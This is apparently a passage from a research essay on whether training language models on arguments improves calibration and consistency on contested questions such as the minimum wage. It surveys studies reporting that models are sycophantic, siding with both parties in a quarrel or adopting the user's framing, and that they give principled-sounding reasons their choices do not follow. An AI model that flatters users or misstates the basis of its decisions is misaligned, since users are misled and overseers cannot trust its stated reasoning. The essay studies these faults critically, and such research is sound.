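However, the share of experts who accept a claim isn't the probability that it is true. If every economist thought job losses 60 percent likely, all of them would lean towards "yes", and a model that matched the share would report 100 percent. Asking experts for probabilities avoids this problem. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) averaged the probabilities that respondents gave for features that might indicate consciousness in AI systems, but it had only 16 surveys, six of them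 complete, and the respondents weren't necessarily experts on digital consciousness. Even a large, well-chosen panel could share a mistake, and a model that had only learned to predict the panel's answers would still look perfectly calibrated.

### Coherent probabilities

A third approach checks a model's probabilities against each other. For example, the probability that a rise cuts employment by at least 5 percent can't exceed the probability that it cuts employment at all. Damani and colleagues ran such a check by adding up a model's confidence in rival answers. Only one answer could be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100 percent. On unfamiliar datasets, the total exceeded 100 percent even after training that rewarded calibration, though by less than after ordinary training.

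Such tests assume that a stated probability reflects something stable in the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this. It inferred models' beliefs from many different responses and found that, for the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the inferred belief's predictive performance. The stated probability was a much poorer summary for weak models.

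This test can reveal a fault, because incoherent probabilities can't all be justified, but passing it proves little. A model that is 99 percent sure of job losses and 1 percent sure of the opposite is coherent, and so is one with the figures reversed.

### Changes in response to evidence

The fourth substitute is to check how confidence changes. Someone who is 80 percent sure of a claim but expects to be 85 percent sure after thinking it over should already be 85 percent sure. New evidence may change a rational person's belief a lot, but the direction of the change shouldn't be predictable from their current belief. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

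He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a test that needs no answer key. They had six models reason about many questions, while GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and rated the expressed belief b from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line to the changes:

> change in b = M × (b before the change) + constant + error

A rational reasoner would have an M of zero. A positive M means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, as they would if the model mostly generated reasons for its initial beliefs. When models reasoned step by step, M averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on value-laden questions from a forum where people invite challenges to their opinions. At an M of 0.103, the gap between a belief that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.3 grows by about 0.05 with each step. Telling models to think critically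 made little difference on average.

On the forecasting questions, where the outcomes were known, models with scores further from zero also made less accurate forecasts. This suggests that the test detects a real fault, and the fault was larger on questions with no answer key. The experiment covered only models' own reasoning, but a researcher could also give a model real studies of the minimum wage in random order and test whether its starting view predicts which way that view shifts.

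A model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score of zero, so a tester would also have to check that strong evidence moves it. A positive score doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. A model might start cautiously, giving 60 percent to claims that are true 80 percent of the time, then reason its way to 80 percent. He et al. could check accuracy on forecasts, but nobody can check it on the value-laden questions.

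### Disputes about values

All four substitutes work better for the claim that a large minimum wage increase reduces employment than for the claim that a government should introduce one. They can still help with a dispute about values when it depends partly on a prediction, such as whether a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty.

Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. One is how to weigh some workers' lost jobs against other workers' higher pay. Later events and further studies of employment wouldn't settle that question, and economists have no special authority on it. A model's probabilities can still be checked for coherence, but complete certainty on either side would pass. The same is true of conflicts between basic principles, such as whether an employer's freedom to agree a wage matters more than a worker's claim to a decent one. Some philosophers assign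 probabilities to moral views, but others deny that such views can be true or false, which would leave a probability with nothing to measure.

### One-sided arguments and overconfidence

Training on arguments may make models overconfident, because a one-sided argument shows how much can be said for a claim and leaves out what can be said against it. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested this effect on people. Some participants read the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute, while others, called jurors, read both sides. Both groups then predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. Those who had read one side leaned towards it in their predictions, and were more confident but generally less accurate than those who had read both. The split in the jurors' opinions served as the answer key, so a similar test would work for disputes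 about values.

Presenting both sides doesn't always improve calibration. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (2002) found that hearing a weak case for one side often made people more confident in the other, especially if they had already heard a strong case for it. A training record that follows a strong labour-cost argument with a weak objection could therefore be worse than one with no objection.

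The evidence from language models is less direct. Experiments have found that one-sided arguments and made-up evidence in a prompt can change models' positions, and that models tend to become more fixed in their views as they reason. But those experiments didn't train models on arguments and then measure both confidence and accuracy. Bare conclusions may be no safer, since they also omit the other side, and they often produced worse calibration than rationales did on the 18 tasks.

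### Written reasons and doubt

The opposing case is that writing out reasons exposes grounds for doubt. A model that has to state its premises may identify one that is weak or doesn't apply to the town in question. If it doesn't, the reader might.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for this in *From Evidence to Judgment*. They trained models to answer questions from sets of documents that might conflict or be inadequate. Before answering, the model judged each document and classified any disagreement, for example as outdated information or conflicting opinions. It then either answered or declined for lack of evidence. Untrained models scored at most 0.429 on declining at the right times, where 1 is perfect, while models trained with the written judgements scored at least 0.826. With a short prompt, models trained on the final responses alone did worse on every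 measure than those trained with the judgements.

Models express doubt much less often when nobody asks them to. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, so hedges gave some indication of error, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a similar gap in a Qwen model, which was right 79.9 percent of the time when it expressed confidence in a claim and 28.3 percent of the time when it said it was unsure. In 67 percent of its answers, it expressed neither confidence nor doubt.

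Nearly a third of the training examples in Mishra and colleagues' experiment ended with the model declining to answer, so the data showed both what inadequate evidence looks like and how to respond to it. A developer who teaches a single verdict on a contested question such as the minimum wage provides no such examples, because every argument in the training data succeeds in supporting that verdict. To learn when the labour-cost argument is weak, a model would probably need examples that apply it to a town with one dominant employer and conclude that the effect could go either way.

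## Consistency among verdicts and between verdicts and reasons

A model may give a sensible forecast about the minimum wage and then contradict it when a user rewords the question. Training on arguments could make this less common. A model that has learned why employers might cut jobs could work out many answers from the same reasons, while one trained on bare conclusions might treat each question separately. But an argument contains more statements that must agree than a bare conclusion does, and a model that argues before it answers can reach opposite verdicts depending on how its argument begins.

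Consistency takes at least four forms, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Kind of consistency | Minimum-wage test | Sign of inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Under reordering and rewording | Offer the options "fewer low-skilled jobs" and "no fewer low-skilled jobs", then swap them | The verdict depends on which option comes first |
| Across logically related questions | A café owner expects a large rise to cost jobs and a waiter expects it not to. Each asks, in a separate chat, who is right | The model agrees with both |
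| Across answer formats and lengths | Ask for a one-word answer, then for a ten-paragraph briefing | The briefing supports the other verdict |
| Between the reason and the act | Ask why a large rise would cost jobs, then ask for a restaurant chain's staffing plan | The model says employers cut jobs that lose money, then keeps such jobs without explaining why |

The tester has to make sure the question stays the same. If "a large rise" becomes "a rise to $20 in rural Mississippi", a good reasoner may well change its answer.

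### Wording and point of view

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had another model rewrite each dilemma without altering the underlying conflict. Small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts, while changes in point of view, such as retelling the story in the third person, altered 24.3 percent. The retellings also dropped the forum's jargon, so the change in point of view may not explain the whole difference.

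The 7.5 percent is hardly evidence of inconsistency, because the models disagreed with themselves on 4 to 13 percent of dilemmas when they simply judged the same text again. Chance alone can produce a lot of reversals. If a model gives its favoured answer with probability p, two independent answers to the same yes-or-no question will differ with probability

> 2p(1 − p)

The argument-first model described earlier, which answers "Yes" to 60 percent of users, would give opposite answers in 48 percent of pairs even if the wording stayed the same. A tester should therefore repeat the original question several times to measure how often the answer changes, and count only the reversals above that rate. This matters most for contested claims, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases.

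### Related questions

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether a model's answers contradict each other when the questions all appeal to the same ethical theory. They used deontology, which is based on rules and duties; utilitarianism, which is based on outcomes; and virtue ethics, which is based on the character of the person acting. They wrote three questions for each theory in each of four scenarios, asking whether a choice was morally correct. In one scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the shop.

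Three models answered all 36 questions. The researchers used Google's Gemini to help translate the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. They then compared the three answers in each set, two at a time.

The highest contradiction rate they report, 78 percent, comes from the dementia scenario under deontology alone, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, their tables show 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18 percent.

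Some of those conflicts are also doubtful. In one worked example, Llama 3.1 8B first answered that whether the lie was right depends on motives and consequences, and later that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. A sensible person could hold both views, but Nokhiz and colleagues treat them as inconsistent because the two descriptions aren't equivalent. A second example, about a library's budget, is more convincing. Llama treated an even split between branches as obligatory in one answer, and in another it said that favouring the busy branches might be justified. But the two questions contained arguments for different policies, so Llama may have been adapting its answers to the user's position.

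The same difficulty would affect a comparison of argument training with bare-conclusion training. "A large rise reduces low-skilled employment" and "a moderate rise may increase it where one firm employs most workers" can both be true, and a model trained on arguments will probably produce more conditional statements like the second. Its longer answers also give a checker more to compare, since two ten-sentence answers contain a hundred pairs of statements across the two, rather than the single pair in two one-sentence answers. A fair test would count conflicts per pair of related statements and have a person check that each conflict is real.

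Developers can train for this kind of consistency directly. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning models to give consistent explanations made them more consistent on related and reworded questions in every dataset studied. These gains were essentially uncorrelated with gains in accuracy (correlation of 0.001). So a developer who made a model's answers about the minimum wage more consistent with each other would have no reason to think the answers had also become more accurate.

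### Short answers and long ones

Format had a larger effect than wording in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment. On a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten dilemmas, they varied whether the explanation came before the verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions at all. Verdicts matched between structured formats in only 67.6 percent of cases, and across all three formats in 35.7 percent. The second figure is probably too low, because without instructions the models gave free-form advice, which another model sorted into categories. When two people sorted a sample weighted towards ambiguous replies, they agreed on only 66.1 percent.

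Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values behind models' short choices with those in their longer answers. They first had models choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Each action had a list of associated values, such as respect or avoiding conflict, which the models didn't see. The researchers treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and used a rating system from multiplayer games to estimate how strongly a model favoured each of 301 values.

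They then asked each model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemmas, starting with its most important values, and inferred its preferences from the order. In all five model families, these preferences correlated only weakly with the ones behind the short choices. The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant improved the match modestly. Preferences inferred from five arguments also matched those from ten or twenty less well than those two matched each other. Preferences were generally less stable on social issues such as crime and automation than on everyday dilemmas, which is discouraging for contested claims.

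However, the two measures would probably differ somewhat even for a perfectly consistent model, because the order in which someone lists considerations can differ from how much each one affects the decision. An economist might open a briefing with labour costs because they are easy to explain, but base the forecast mainly on recent studies. For the minimum wage, it would be simpler to compare the verdicts and ignore the order of the arguments.

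### Rewarding good arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that rewarding a model for the quality of its arguments made its verdicts steadier but not better.

They took their training dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model extracted 185 candidates and translated each into a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. For instance, one duty might require a man to steal bread for a starving child while the other forbids stealing. A logic solver then checked three conditions:

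> P and D₁ can both hold.

> P and D₂ can both hold.

> P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold.

These conditions rule out easy compromises, and 156 dilemmas met them. But the solver checked only the translation, which could not express that one duty matters more than the other.

The researchers paired every dilemma with five ethical frameworks: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. This gave 780 prompts, each requiring an argument from one framework. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, wrote eight answers to each prompt and then judged them itself in a tournament. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders, considering 15 aspects of argument quality, and named an overall winner each time. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

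From these results, the training procedure estimated a strength s for each answer, using

> P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. With ν = 2, for example, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. The reward was the answer's strength minus a penalty for being longer than the other answers in its group:

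> rᵢ = sᵢ − 0.30 × (length of answer i − average length) / standard deviation of the lengths

The procedure made an answer more probable if its reward was above the average reward of the other seven answers, and less probable if it was below. The updates applied only to the visible answer, not to the reasoning the model wrote before it.

The researchers tested the model on three outside benchmarks. The first has 680 ambiguous moral choices, each presented with the options in both orders. The second has 1,391 posts asking for personal advice, each in two versions told from opposite sides. In the third, the task is to give the moral of a fable. As an alternative to training, the researchers also prompted the original model with four worked examples, either picked at random or chosen to show the desired behaviour. The table gives percentages.

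| Measure | Original model | After training | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

Training more than halved the first kind of inconsistency and left the second almost unchanged. A model that sides with both people in the same quarrel is sycophantic and also contradicts itself across related questions, as when it agrees with both the café owner and the waiter. Only swapping the options would not have revealed this contradiction.

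The drop in reversals from 14.3 to 6.6 percent may also mean only that the model became more decisive, without reconsidering any of the dilemmas. If all the reversals came from chance, the formula for repeated answers shows that the model could achieve this drop by raising the probability of its favoured option from about 92 to 97 percent. The change in its prose fits this explanation. Between the first and second pass through the training prompts, its answers used "must" and "should" more and "because" and "though" less, and the reward favoured words like "must" more than any other stylistic feature the researchers tracked.

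On the first two measures, showing the original model four chosen examples worked better than training, so the model could already give steadier verdicts with examples alone. But the examples also made it accept the user's framing much more often, and it declared 32 of 587 fairly clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 before. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict takes its premises from the user's message because that is the easiest source. If a café owner asked about the minimum wage, such a model might give a firm forecast based on the owner's account of the local labour market.

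The rise in framing acceptance is less secure than the other results because the trained model scored its own answers. A larger model that rescored them also found a rise, but from 54.3 to 58.6 percent, so the two judges evidently applied very different standards. The researchers trained one size of model, with a single run for each version. Two variations on the method, one using invented dilemmas and the other also updating the model's reasoning, matched the gain under reordering but were about four points more sycophantic.

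No version learned from verdicts alone, so the experiment shows what can happen when a developer rewards arguments, but not whether rewarding or training on bare conclusions would have gone better or worse. The reward also never depended on reaching a particular verdict, whereas a developer teaching a contested claim would have one in mind. Adding an arm that rewards agreement with a chosen verdict, regardless of the argument, would allow a comparison between rewarding arguments and rewarding conclusions.

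### Stated reasons and choices

The remaining kind of consistency is between a model's reasons and its acts. Argument training should improve this kind most if the model actually uses its reasons. Two studies have measured it in models without such training.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which of ten basic values, such as security or achievement, they would encourage when advising someone with a given problem. They then had the models write the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning, and another model identified the values the advice supported. On their scale of agreement between the two sets of values, random answers score about 0.30 and a perfect match scores 1. Adding the reasoning steps lowered agreement in three of the four models. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell from 0.442 to 0.399, while Gemini 3 Flash's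 rose from 0.477 to 0.498.

Rakshit and colleagues conclude that models can produce what looks like principled reasoning without acting on it. But the models stated their values without first working through the problem, so reasoning may have given them grounds to change their answers. GPT-4o often raised values such as achievement and power in its reasoning and left them out of its advice, as a thoughtful adviser would after considering them and deciding against them. Still, agreement between stated values and advice was low even without the reasoning step, so a model's list of values seems to be a poor guide to its advice.

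Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a mismatch within single answers. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. A judge model sorted the replies into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86 percent of the models' replies, compared with roughly 20 percent for people.

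Reasons and choices broadly agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But some mid-sized models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, consistently gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues assigned to lower stages. This gap was smallest in large models trained for reasoning. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable to human raters also teaches them to sound morally mature without improving their moral judgment to match, though they describe this as a correlational inference.

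Their measure of the gap is open to question. Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and people at the same stage can disagree about whether to steal the drug. A principled argument for obeying the law is consistent with a decision to obey it, even if people at lower stages would make the same decision. The minimum wage allows a cleaner test because arguments about it imply predictions. If a model's argument is that employers cut jobs that cost more than they bring in, we can check whether its staffing plan follows from that.

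### Fluency without judgment

Training on arguments could plausibly produce the mismatch that Kasat and colleagues describe. Most of that training goes into reproducing the argument's wording, so the model might learn to talk about labour costs like an economist but still make decisions the way it did before.

Rewards that cover both the wording and the choice may reduce this risk. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist. A response earned 3 points for the choice that fit the framework and lost 1 for the other choice. It earned another 0.3 points for each of the framework's typical words, up to 2 points. A response with the wrong choice could therefore earn at most 1 point, however many of these words it used, which is less than the 3 points for the right choice with none of them.

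On 50 unfamiliar dilemmas, the utilitarian copy's relative preference for its framework rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657 (the scores for the three frameworks add up to 1). The virtue copy did not improve on its starting score of 0.586. These are the best scores at any point in training, selected using the same 50 dilemmas, so they are somewhat inflated. An and Du didn't train a model on decisions alone, although De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite their work to support the view that models trained only on final decisions make brittle judgments.

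In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) compared a reward for moral actions with a reward for moral reasoning and found that the two worked about equally well in the largest model. In small models, however, rewarding the reasoning may teach moral language more than moral behaviour.

The best evidence that reasons can affect conduct comes from the model spec midtraining experiments, where explaining a model's rules reduced misuse of those rules more than adding subrules did. The experiments measured actions, so fluent language alone couldn't have produced the result. But those models read the reasons in documents about how they should behave, and nobody rewarded them for arguing well. It is uncertain whether documents about employers and wages would affect a staffing plan in the same way.

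An experimenter could check whether a model's verdict depends on its stated reason by changing the facts behind that reason. Suppose a restaurant chain's minimum wage is about to rise from $15 to $20 an hour, and the model is told that each kitchen assistant brings in $24 an hour and each greeter $17. The labour-cost argument implies that the chain should keep the assistants and cut greeters. A second version of the task swaps the two figures. A model that uses the argument should reverse its plan. A model that has learned only the argument's wording might cite labour costs but cut greeters both times, perhaps because they sound easier to do without. A model trained on bare conclusions should take the same test, since pretraining may already have taught it enough economics to pass.
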